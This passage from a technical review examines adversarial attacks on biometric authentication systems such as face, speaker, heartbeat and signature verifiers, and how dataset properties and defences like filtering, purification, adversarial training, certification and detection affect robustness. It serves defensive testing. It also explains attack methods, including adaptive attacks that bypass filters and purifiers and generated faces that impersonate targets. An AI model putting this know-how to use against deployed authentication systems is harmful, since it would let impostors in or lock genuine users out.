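Using fewer input features can also make a model more vulnerable. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) tested classifiers of everyday sounds that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of a sound's spectrum. With 13 coefficients instead of 20 or more, recognition was 14% lower and the classifiers were extremely vulnerable. The discarded detail had probably helped maintain the margin between the sounds and the decision boundary.

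Radio studies are sometimes more encouraging, but they assume a less informed attacker. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, found that perturbations computed on raw radio samples did not transfer directly to networks that use frequency data, or the reverse. Those networks recognised modulation types, not devices. Yuan and Sahay (2025) studied device recognition in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*. An eavesdropper using a time-frequency representation of the signal could still tell trusted transmitters from untrusted ones, despite perturbations meant to prevent it. The transmitter did not know which representation the eavesdropper used.

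A white-box attacker knows how the model transforms its input and can compute gradients through that transform. Ma and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded against networks that used spectrograms. Changing the representation may not help much even against an attacker who doesn't know about the change, if the old and new representations are closely related. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed attacks on a speaker model that used mel spectra and tried them on one that used MFCCs, which are normally derived from mel spectra. The second model's accuracy fell from 81% to 62.25%, and its false acceptance rate rose from 16% to 46%.

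Cropping out the background should help when the background contains no information about the user, as in the example with 300 constant values. A tight crop can also remove hair, ears or part of a pen stroke and so reduce the margin. The linear example is a reason to test tighter crops, but it does not show that they make a face or signature system more robust.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation can make a model sensitive to tiny physical changes. Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier can become much more vulnerable, with no loss of accuracy, when its boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly varies. This scaling makes such directions as prominent as any other. They also found in experiments that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduces the tilt.

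A biometric test of these choices would start from one set of high-quality recordings and train several networks for each representation, resolution or crop. The attacker should always alter the original recording and compute gradients through the resizing or transform, so that ε keeps the same physical meaning. The tester can then compare each user's halving strength across these choices, alongside the clean FRR, and report both the RMS and the total L2 change.

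## Distance between users, samples per user and class balance

Two systems with the same network and input features can differ in robustness because of who is in the dataset and what they recorded. In *Adversarial Attacks Impact on the Neural Network Performance and Visual Perception*, Usoltsev and colleagues assume that the dataset's characteristics affect how well an attack works. They used only one signature dataset and attacked only one user, so they could not test this assumption.

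*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on how data affects robustness. Most experiments used images, and most papers examined one property of the data at a time. The survey is therefore a better guide to which properties might matter in authentication than to how much they matter.

### Distance between classes

An attacker has to move an input from one user's region into another's, so users whose data lies far apart should be harder to confuse. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took four image datasets and measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The table leaves out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

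| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the ratio as 3 to 7, which fits every dataset except the last. A ratio above 2 guarantees that a robust classifier exists. For example, suppose every recording Ana could make is at least 0.10 from every recording anyone else could make, and the system names the user whose possible recordings are nearest. After a perturbation of 0.04, Ana's input is at most 0.04 from her own recordings and at least 0.06 from everyone else's, so the system still names her.

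This rule needs a list of every recording each user could make, which no training set contains. Like Pal and colleagues' proof, it therefore doesn't show how to train a robust classifier.

For these datasets, then, overlap between the classes is not a good explanation for a network's vulnerability. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods. Even with methods designed for robustness, networks did much better on training images than on new ones. But too little data can also cause that gap, so the dataset may still be partly responsible. A robust classifier can exist for a dataset that has too few examples for training to find it.

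The distances are also less informative than they seem. An L∞ distance of 0.212 means only that at least one pixel value differs by 54 grey levels, and two photographs of the same person taken a second apart often differ by that much at some pixel. With randomly shuffled labels, the classes would probably still be far enough apart for the theorem to apply, although a model would have nothing to learn. In authentication, the distance between users is informative only when compared with the distance between recordings from the same user.

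Xiong and colleagues report that Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack, and found that it falls as the classes move apart. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this minimum was below the error of the best defended networks, which again suggests that the classes are not too close together.

### Density within a class

A class is dense if its samples lie close together. In the earlier score model of the accuracy curve, less spread makes the curve steeper but doesn't change the halfway strength. Density could still matter through training, because sparse examples constrain the network's boundary only weakly. If Ana nearly always records in a quiet room, the network may place its boundary badly around her one recording from a train.

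Several studies in the survey found that adversarial examples are common in such sparse regions. Naseer and colleagues also concluded that differences in density between classes predict vulnerability better than differences in sample count. However, they identified low-density classes by increasing the perturbation and noting which classes failed first. This method measures vulnerability itself, so it isn't independent evidence that low density causes vulnerability.

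### Why robust learning needs more samples

A few recordings can be enough to recognise a user reliably but not enough to resist an attack. Suppose a recording has 40,000 values, each measured relative to other people's average. Ana's average is 1 for every value, and each recording varies randomly around its speaker's average with a standard deviation of 5. The system stores the average of Ana's enrolment recordings as a reference. To score a new recording, it multiplies each value by the matching reference value and adds up the products. Ana scores about 40,000, other people about 0, and the threshold is 20,000.

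With a single enrolment recording, the system refuses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Ana's clean attempts. Adding more recordings barely changes that rate, but it makes a large difference under FGSM.

| Enrolment recordings | ε at which half of Ana's attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

In a reference made from one recording, most values are several units away from the correct value of 1. These errors largely cancel in an ordinary login because the random variation in Ana's new recording is unrelated to them. They do not cancel under FGSM, so larger errors help the attacker more.

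The example resembles a result by Schmidt and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) summarises it: for two classes with normally distributed data, one sample can be enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of ε²√d / log d samples, where d is the number of input values.

Prach and Lampert proved that the gap can be far larger. In a small version of their construction, each input has 16 features that are either +1 or −1, and an unknown table assigns each of the 65,536 combinations to one of two users. A 17th feature is +0.01 for one user and −0.01 for the other. An ordinary learner can tell the users apart perfectly from the 17th feature, but an attacker can erase that feature with a change of 0.01. A robust classifier has to rely on the other 16 features, and 1,024 training samples reveal the assigned user for at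 most one combination in 64. Averaged over all possible tables, no learning method reaches 51% accuracy under attack.

Their experiments suggest that real images contain similar faint cues. Removing the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained was still about 85% accurate. With only the 16 strongest directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, accuracy on new images was about 43%. A voice dataset could contain such a cue if each user enrols on their own phone, because the network might learn the phone's faint hum instead of the voice.

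On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy. This is the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation within an L2 change of 0.14. More computing on the same data helped much less.

The need for more data also depends on the distance between the classes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that robust learning of linear classifiers needs many more samples when ε is close to this distance, but no extra samples when ε is much smaller.

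The effect of enrolling a user with only a few recordings depends on the network's design. An identification network learns about each user from that user's own samples, and the signature dataset had an average of 111 per user. A verification network learns mostly from other people, and the new user's recordings only determine the reference. Extra enrolment recordings can make the reference less noisy, but they can't make up for training the network on too few people. They also help less if they all come from one session, because they share the same background noise and any temporary change in the user's voice, such as from a cold.

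Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to use several enrolment recordings of a heartbeat in *A novel dictionary attack on ECG authentication system using adversarial optimization*. The system can average their embeddings, or it can store them all and accept a match with any one. Averaging reduces noise. Accepting any match makes it harder to lock out the genuine user, but at the same threshold it gives an impostor several targets.

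### Imbalance, wrong labels and the number of users

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which favours users with many samples. Suppose Boris's and Carla's scores are normally distributed with averages 4 units apart and standard deviations of 1. With equal numbers of samples, the boundary that makes the fewest errors is halfway between them, 2 units from each average. If Boris supplies nine times as many samples, the best boundary moves toward Carla by

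ln(9) / 4 = 0.55

An attack then has to shift Carla's score by only 1.45 units to make half of her attempts fail, compared with 2.55 for Boris. If their averages were 8 units apart, the boundary would move by only 0.27, and the distances would be 3.73 for Carla and 4.27 for Boris. This agrees with a theoretical result in the survey, by Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the one in the speaker study), that the gap in robustness between classes depends on both imbalance and separation. Wu and colleagues found that robustness is also harder to achieve in image datasets where many classes have few samples.

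When each user has a separate classifier, as in Hafemann and colleagues' signature system, the training classes are imbalanced. The classifier learns from a few signatures by the user and many by other people, so training has to give the user's own signatures more weight.

Wrong labels can create weak spots inside a user's region. If a recording of Ana is labelled as Boris and the network learns that label, it assigns a small patch around the recording to Boris, and an attacker can push Ana's other recordings into that patch. Sanyal and colleagues, also in the survey, proved that a classifier that fits random label errors in a large training set is likely to be vulnerable, and showed that the risk rises with the share of wrong labels. Such errors can enter authentication data when relatives share a device or someone records a session under the wrong account.

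Enrolling more people increases the chance that one of them is similar enough to an existing user for an attack to confuse the two. If 0.1% of the population is close enough to Ana for a given attack to confuse them with her, the chance that at least one other enrolled user is that close is 1.2% with 13 users and 63% with 1,000. Sanyal and colleagues found that finer labels, such as dog breeds instead of "dog", make networks more robust, and Shamir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. These results seem to suggest that more classes help, but they concern more detailed labels for similar data, not the addition of new people.

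This matters for identification, where the system can mistake Ana for any of those users. In verification, the system compares Ana only with her own reference, so enrolling more people doesn't make it easier to lock her out. Training the network on more people may make it more robust.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

*SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) introduced the four user types in "Doddington's zoo" in a study of speakers. It did not cover adversarial perturbations, so the last column of the table is an inference from each type's margin.

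| Type | In ordinary use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | The system works normally for them | Typical margin |
| Goats | The system often fails to recognise them | A small ε may lock them out |
| Lambs | Other people easily pass as them | A small ε may let an impostor in |
| Wolves | They easily pass as other people | Their recordings are good starting points for an attacker |

In the score model fitted to Mahmoudifar's face data, the halfway strength for genuine pairs was about 0.0085. For a goat whose scores average 0.35 instead of 0.57, it would be about 0.003.

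Doddington and colleagues used telephone speech from a 1998 NIST evaluation. To exclude other causes of variation, they kept only women's recordings made with one type of microphone. Statistical tests showed that speakers differed more than chance would explain in all three respects. Among 39 speakers with at least five test recordings, the most goat-like quarter accounted for 75% of the false rejections.

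The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The false rejection rate was 1% and the whole dataset had only 535 genuine attempts, so the figure rests on about five refusals at most. Doddington and colleagues also ranked the speakers by the same scores that produced the refusals, which guarantees that goats are refused more often.

Doddington and colleagues found no correlation between being a goat and being a lamb or a wolf. If this also holds under attack, a tester can't use the users who are easy to lock out to predict which ones are easy to impersonate. They warn that the types are probably points on a continuum, and that some of the differences may come from the telephone rather than the speaker.

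Lambs and wolves also exist in neural systems. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on heartbeat recordings and found that different users' embeddings form clusters. They then optimised artificial heartbeats to match as many people in a cluster as possible. At a threshold that accepts 1% of ordinary impostors, the attack succeeded against 20% of users on average, without any recording of them. With five attempts, which NIST's limits on consecutive failures would allow, it succeeded against up to 62%.

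### Skin colour, gender and age

Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, tested whether some faces are harder to impersonate than others. They attacked VGG-Face, which identifies 2,622 celebrities, using full knowledge of its weights. The attack repeated small FGSM steps until the network classified the image as the chosen target. They counted an attack as a success if the root-mean-square change in grey levels was within a limit, and considered changes above 2 easy to see.

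The researchers sorted celebrities by hand to study demographic differences, and kept only those whose labels they all agreed on. This gave 100 young white men, 100 young white women, 69 young Black men and 100 older white men. The young white men were the attackers in all four group tests.

| Attackers and targets | Success at a limit of 1.5 | Success at a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random celebrities attacking each other (average of ten samples) | 10.4% | 39.9% |
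| Young white men attacking each other | 25.65% | Not stated |
| Young white men attacking young white women | Not stated | About 40% |
| Young white men attacking older white men | Not stated | About 40% |
| Young white men attacking young Black men | Not stated | 31.85% |

Attackers did best against people of their own skin colour, gender and age. The fair comparison for the 25.65% is the 10.4% in the same column, because the 31.85% was measured with a larger allowed change.

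Li and colleagues conclude that impersonation is hardest when the attacker and target differ in skin colour. The thousands of attacked pairs include only 69 Black men as targets, so the 8-point gap in the last column is less certain than the number of pairs suggests. If the same targets were hard for every attacker to impersonate, each target would count as roughly one observation, and the gap would have a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone.

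The design also measures how much the attacker and target differ, so it can't show whether one group is safer. Black attackers might have found the Black targets easier than the white ones. The people in the network's training data were also mostly white and young, which could have produced the result. That makes it hard to accept the researchers' further conclusion that the network relies more on colour than on shape and texture.

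Individual attackers varied far more than the groups did. At a limit of 2, one white woman could pass as 58% of all the celebrities, an Asian man as 17.7% and an Indian man as 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because most faces in the dataset are white. But they compared only one person of each kind, so the woman could equally have been a wolf, or her photograph could have happened to have a small margin.

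Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, studied perturbations that people add to their own photographs to avoid recognition. They found that face embeddings cluster by demographic group and that the perturbations work less well for minority groups. The same effect could make minority users harder to lock out of an authentication system. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked chatbots that identify people in photographs. They found that people of the same gender were easier to confuse with each other and that Black celebrities were harder both to disguise and to imitate. However, they tested only ten people and consider the groups too small to support conclusions.

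### Testing one property at a time

A tester can start by checking which properties go with vulnerability in an existing system:

1. Fix the network, threshold and attack. For every user, record the smallest ε that breaks each genuine attempt, and from these the halving strength.
2. Check whether users differ by more than chance. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which Doddington and colleagues used on speakers' scores, also works on these values of ε.
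3. Measure each user's distance to others. For each attempt, find the nearest attempt by anyone else, using the same norm as ε, and take the median. Use equally many attempts per user, because the nearest distance shrinks as samples are added.
4. Measure each user's spread as the median distance between two of their own attempts, and count their training samples and sessions.
5. Rank the users by halving strength and by each property, and compare the rankings.

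For the Kruskal–Wallis test, rank all N attempts together and add up the ranks for each user. If user i has nᵢ attempts with a rank total of Rᵢ, then

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ(Rᵢ² / nᵢ) − 3(N + 1)

With 22 users, H exceeds about 32.7 by chance only 5% of the time. The attempts should come from separate sessions because the test requires independent attempts.

For step 5, Spearman's rank correlation is

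ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (U(U² − 1))

where U is the number of users and d is the difference between a user's two ranks. If the property has no effect, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(U − 1). With 22 users that is 0.22, so a correlation weaker than about 0.43 could easily be chance.

A correlation doesn't establish the cause, because users with few samples may also have unusual voices or old phones. The next step is to change one property, retrain the network and repeat the attack.

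| Property | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Train on 5, 10, 20 or 40 recordings per user | Number of sessions and training steps |
| Distance | Remove one user's nearest neighbour, or a random other user for comparison | Number of users and samples |
| Spread | Take recordings from one session or from several | Number of recordings |
| Balance | Give one user a tenth as many samples as the others | Total number of samples |
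| Labels | Swap 1% or 5% of the labels | The recordings |
| Number of users | Enrol 10, 20 or 40 people | Samples per user |

The attack, the test recordings and the rule for choosing the threshold should be the same for every version. Retraining each version several times from different random starting weights shows how much the halving strength varies by chance. Prach and Lampert kept the amount of computing constant by training for proportionally more passes when they used less data.

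It is often difficult to change one property without changing the others. Enrolling more people, for example, usually brings each user's nearest neighbour closer, so the tester should measure distance, spread and balance again after every change. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that, in ordinary face recognition, the only control that notably reduced women's false rejection rate was equalising how much of the face was visible in men's and women's photographs. Without that control, a tester could have mistaken an effect of the photographs for an effect of gender.

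The signature dataset is large enough that attacking all 22 users instead of one could reveal a strong link between halving strength and either the distance between users or the number of samples per user. Testing whether the link holds for other people's signatures would require a second dataset.

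## Measuring what a defence changes

A defence can look better than it is if the test attacker does not know about it, or if nobody counts the genuine users it turns away when there is no attack. A fair test has three parts:

1. Plot the whole security evaluation curve with and without the defence. Apply ε to the input before the defence processes it.
2. Reset the threshold on clean data so that the false acceptance rate stays the same, and report how much the clean FRR rises.
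3. Repeat the attack with gradients computed through the defence. At each ε, keep whichever result shows more damage.

The third part is an adaptive attack. The earlier verifier, with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), shows how much it can matter. The genuine user's input of (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30, and an attacker needs an ε of 0.20 to get it refused. Suppose the operator adds a blur that replaces all three values with their average. The clean score drops to 0.267, so the system refuses the user even without an attack. The operator lowers the threshold to 0.20 to compensate.

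An attacker who doesn't know about the blur still lowers the first and third values and raises the second. These changes mostly cancel in the average, so the attacker needs an ε of 0.50, and the blur seems to have made the system two and a half times as robust. An attacker who knows about the blur lowers all three values and needs an ε of only 0.167, so the defended system is easier to attack than the original.

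### Filtering the input

An input filter changes every input slightly before the network receives it, and is meant to destroy the perturbation but preserve the face. Mahmoudifar tested four filters on the 400 face pairs from the attack experiment: JPEG compression at quality 50, a Gaussian blur with a radius of one pixel, a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and a reduction to 4 bits per colour channel. The system filtered both photographs in each pair. The table shows the results at ε = 0.010. Its last column gives the ε at which PGD reduces the unfiltered system to the same accuracy, interpolated from the undefended curve.

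| Filter | Clean FRR | Clean FAR | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Equivalent ε without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 44.25% | 34.0% | 0.010 |
| JPEG | 0% | 1.0% | 66.5% | 59.25% | 0.0059 |
| Blur | 0.5% | 1.5% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 0.0064 |
| 4-bit colour | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.25% | 51.75% | 0.0070 |
| Median | 0% | 0.5% | 59.25% | 50.75% | 0.0071 |

JPEG compression did best, but an attacker could still restore the original damage with an ε about 1.7 times as large. That estimate applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, because Mahmoudifar computed the perturbations on the unfiltered system. Mahmoudifar therefore calls the results preliminary and warns that an adaptive attacker might reduce or bypass the benefit.

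An attacker can adapt to these filters without much difficulty. A blur is a weighted average, so gradients pass through it exactly. JPEG compression and colour reduction round values, which makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can overcome this form of gradient masking by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Rounding also removes less of the perturbation than it seems to. With 4 bits per channel, the remaining levels are about 17 grey levels apart. Most changes of 1.3 grey levels disappear, but about one value in 13 crosses a rounding boundary and changes by 17, so the average change is still about 1.3.

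The clean error rates are also uncertain. The unfiltered system had judged all 400 pairs correctly, so a filter could add errors but not correct any. Zero refusals in 200 genuine pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%. Mahmoudifar kept the threshold at 0.227 for every filter. This probably made little difference, since no filter moved the average genuine score by more than 0.01, but the clean FRR depends on the few scores near the threshold. Running all 3,789 test pairs through each filter, and setting a new threshold for each filter, would give a better estimate.

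### Purifying the input with noise

Purification is an attempt to remove the perturbation from an input before the network receives it. Many purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. These purifiers add noise to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise.

AudioPure, an existing purifier for sound, adds noise to a recording and then removes it. Bai and colleagues tested these stages separately to find out which one protects a speaker verifier. Under 50 steps of momentum FGSM, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 69.35%. The rate did not change when they left out both stages and the purifier only rescaled the recording. The full purifier reduced it to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it reduced it to 4.05%, so nearly all of the protection came from the noise.

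They then trained a network, PnP-Diff, to predict better noise for each recording. The system mixes this noise with random noise and adds the mixture to the recording. The speaker verifier's weights stay fixed during training. The loss falls as the purified clean recording and its purified attacked copy become more similar to the clean original, until both similarities reach 0.9.

With PnP-Diff, the EER under the same attack fell from 69.35% to 4.45%, while the clean EER rose from 1.25% to 1.75%. That rise means about ten more genuine attempts refused and ten more impostor attempts accepted per 2,000 of each. The FRR at the deployed threshold could have changed by a different amount.

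The attackers in the table's third column ignored the purifier. Those in the fourth knew its weights and computed gradients through it.

| Purifier | Clean EER | EER, purifier ignored | EER, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Plain random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
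| PnP-Gaussian (a simpler learned version) | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |

Plain random noise defended slightly better than PnP-Diff when the attacker ignored the defence, but its EER was almost four times PnP-Diff's when the attacker adapted to it. Testing only with the first kind of attacker would have missed this weakness.

The adaptive results for AudioPure and PnP-Diff may also overstate how well these defences work. AudioPure and plain noise distort recordings by almost the same amount (signal-to-distortion ratios of 12.5 and 12.4 dB), and the noise gives AudioPure most of its protection. Yet the adaptive attack was far more damaging against plain noise. Either AudioPure's noise removal matters much more against an adaptive attacker, or the extra network weakened the attack by making useful gradients harder to obtain. A tester could check by running the recordings that defeated plain noise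 through the AudioPure system. An EER well above 10.40% would show that the direct attack was too weak.

The adaptive attack could be strengthened in two other ways. The purifier draws new random noise every time, so a stronger attacker would average the gradient over many draws, which Bai and colleagues do not mention doing. They also stopped after 50 steps, although the attack on the unprotected network was still improving at that point.

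All of these attacks tried to get impostors accepted. The results therefore don't show whether purification gives a locked-out user access again.

### Adversarial training

Filters and purifiers leave the network as it is. Adversarial training changes its weights, by training it on attacked inputs with the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues, whose work on PGD came up earlier, described this as a min-max problem:

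minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each training input. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting perturbed inputs. Training with a weak inner attack can produce a network that resists only that attack.

In the earlier linear example with 400 input values, the leftover weights on the 300 background values let FGSM move the score by 16ε instead of 10ε. Ordinary training may leave these weights in place, because removing them doesn't improve clean accuracy. Under attack, each one reduces the margin by 0.02ε, so adversarial training pushes them towards zero.

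In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained face recognition networks against semantic edits, such as a slightly older face or a different pose. Their attack, BoundStyle, represents a photograph as a code in StyleGAN3, a network that generates faces. It adjusts the code by gradient steps until the generated face no longer matches the enrolled photograph. The budget β limits the L2 size of the change to the code, not to the pixels.

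The StyleAT defence retrains a face network on three kinds of input: clean photographs, photographs edited by BoundStyle, and edited photographs with an added pixel perturbation of up to 24/255. To limit computation, the researchers used only three BoundStyle steps and two PGD steps, but each network still took about four days to train on eight GPUs. They set the threshold to accept 1% of clean impostors. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that a ResNet accepted under a 30-step attack by someone who knew the defended weights. The photographs come from two public collections, LFW and VGG-Face.

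| β | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

Defensive training shifted the acceptance curve only slightly. On LFW, acceptance falls to 50% at a β of about 2.7 without the defence and just over 3 with it. On VGG-Face, the corresponding values are about 2.4 and 2.5. At β = 3 on VGG-Face, the defence increased acceptance by one pair out of 156. This β is a stress test, since people also find it much harder to match faces edited this heavily.

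The defence did not visibly reduce performance on clean pairs, although 372 pairs are too few to rule out a small reduction. Reporting the gain at a single perturbation budget would have been misleading, because on LFW it ranges from about 4 points at β = 1 to 13.5 points at β = 2.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked another network, RepVGG, with DiffPrivate, an existing method that edits faces with a diffusion model. At the largest budget on LFW, the undefended network accepted 38.0% of genuine pairs. StyleAT raised this by 51 points, to 88.9%, when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended network, but by only 12 points, to 50.0%, when the attacker used the defended network's own weights.

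### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for the set of perturbations searched in its inner maximisation. An attack with a larger ε can go outside that set, and so may one that uses a different norm, a semantic edit or a physical disguise such as a wig. Some robustness can carry over to these attacks, but testers have to measure how much.

Shapira and colleagues found that training on pixel perturbations alone changed robustness to BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. It raised robustness to DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, probably because that attack also leaves faint pixel noise. A defence can also make other attacks more effective. Under BoundStyle at β = 3, a network trained to resist adversarial patches and eyeglasses accepted 28.9% of genuine VGG-Face pairs, compared with 34.6% for the undefended network.

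The same mismatch affects filters and purifiers. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, common filters added at most 6 points against BoundStyle but up to 31.5 against DiffPrivate. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for images, added up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but subtracted up to 6 points against BoundStyle.

An attacker can also dispense with the original photograph. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, generated new faces that look like one person but match another:

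1. Compute the embeddings of many faces that share a trait, for example women's faces, and find the 100 directions in which they vary most.
2. Project the target's embedding onto the space that these directions span.
3. Turn the result back into a face, using a network trained to reverse embeddings.

The attack can produce a woman's face that the system accepts as a male target. With full access to a face network, it succeeded for 80% to nearly 100% of targets, depending on the trait and dataset. The attack can't be described by an ε, because ε limits the distance from a clean input and this attack has no clean input.

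The attack works because an attacker needs only a fraction of a face embedding's directions to pass the match threshold. If the embedding has d numbers and the attacker uses k directions, a random embedding and its projection onto those directions have an average similarity of about √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 512, that is 0.44, above the network's threshold of at most 0.24. To reach a threshold τ, the attacker needs about dτ² directions. For d = 512, that is about 30 for a threshold of 0.24 and 120 for 0.48.

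Raising the threshold is one possible defence, but Kim and colleagues report that doing so on an existing network sharply increases false rejections. They instead trained a prototype from scratch to work with a stricter threshold, pulling each person's embeddings closer together and keeping different people's apart. In the black-box version of the attack, with the same number of queries, the success rate fell by more than 80% compared with two ordinary networks. This is encouraging as a defence against impersonation, but it does not show whether small perturbations could lock genuine users out of the stricter system.

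### Certified bounds

Every result so far depends on the attack used to measure it. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the decision. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* that this guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. For an identification network whose top score leads the next by m, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the decision cannot change if

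‖δ‖ < c · m / K

where c is about 0.71 for the L2 norm and 0.5 for L∞. Ana's lead over Boris is 1.5, so with K = 1 no L2 change below 1.06 can make the system name someone else. With K = 10, the guarantee shrinks to 0.106. For a verifier whose similarity score has constant K, the same reasoning gives a radius of |s − τ| / K. The average genuine score in Mahmoudifar's attack test was 0.38 above the threshold, which would give a radius of 0.38 if K were 1.

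Most certification research concerns classifiers with a fixed list of classes, but a face verifier must handle people who were not in its training data. Paik and colleagues extended the Lipschitz approach to this case. They found that applying an existing training method to typical face systems gave guarantees for only very small perturbations, and proposed a different method that gives guarantees for larger ones.

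Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes it as a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. If certified robust accuracy is 40% and accuracy under PGD is 65%, the true robust accuracy lies between those two values. Narrowing the gap would require a tighter proof or a stronger attack.

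StyleAT has no certificate, and certificates can also fail. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round. Murray found inputs for which a formally verified certifier gave a guarantee that the running network violated. Someone who controls the weights can cause such false certificates on ordinary test images at standard values of ε. To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately and allows for it in the certificate. Even a correct certificate covers only changes within its norm and radius, so it doesn't protect against a generated face.

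### Detecting attacks

A detector is meant to identify attacked inputs so that the system can treat them differently. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind PnP-Diff, presents a mask diffusion detector for speaker verification. It hides 10% of a recording's spectrogram, adds noise, and has a diffusion model reconstruct the whole spectrogram, guided by a transcript of the words. The verifier then scores both the original recording and the reconstruction. A clean recording should score about the same both times, while an attacked one should lose the score that the attack produced. The detector flags a recording if the two scores differ by more than a limit set on clean recordings.

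In a test with 1,000 attacked recordings, the mask diffusion detector caught 98.0% when set to flag 10% of clean recordings, and 96.9% when set to flag 5%. In the 2026 study, it caught 94.1% when set to flag 1%, and PnP-Diff used in the same way caught 96.6%. The mask diffusion detector is less useful as a purifier. Passing every recording through it reduced the EER under PGD from 73.2% to 18.0%, but raised the clean EER from 1.4% to 4.0%.

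False alarms add to the clean FRR if the system refuses flagged recordings. Suppose the verifier refuses 1.4% of genuine attempts and false alarms are independent of those refusals. The total clean FRR is then 2.4% at a false alarm rate of 1%, 6.3% at 5% and 11.3% at 10%. The last two exceed NIST's 5% target. If attacks are rare, most alarms are also false. If one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 96.9% of attacks and flags 5% of clean attempts raises about 51 false alarms for every attack it catches.

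For a user whose own inputs are under attack, refusing flagged recordings can make things worse. Suppose malware alters all of Ana's recordings and the verifier alone would refuse half of them. If the detector catches 96.9% of the altered recordings and the system refuses those, at most 3.1% of her attempts can succeed. The detector has stopped the attacker from controlling the score but has completed the lockout. (This assumes that the detector works as well on lockout attacks as on the impersonation attacks in the study.)

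Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect detector of face deepfakes would not establish whether the person in an edited photograph is the enrolled user. Some edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, so refusing every flagged image would burden legitimate users.

An alarm can still help if it leads to something other than a refusal. The system could ask for a PIN or a security key, or warn the user that the device may be compromised. The operator would also learn from the alarm that a series of refusals may be an attack and not just poor readings. A tester should therefore record what happens after the alarm, including how many genuine users eventually get in and how long it takes them.

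Detectors need an adaptive test too. An attacker who knows about the mask diffusion detector could search for a perturbation that survives reconstruction by adding a loss penalty for any difference between the two scores. The 2025 study includes no such attack, so its detection rates apply only to attackers who do not know about the detector.
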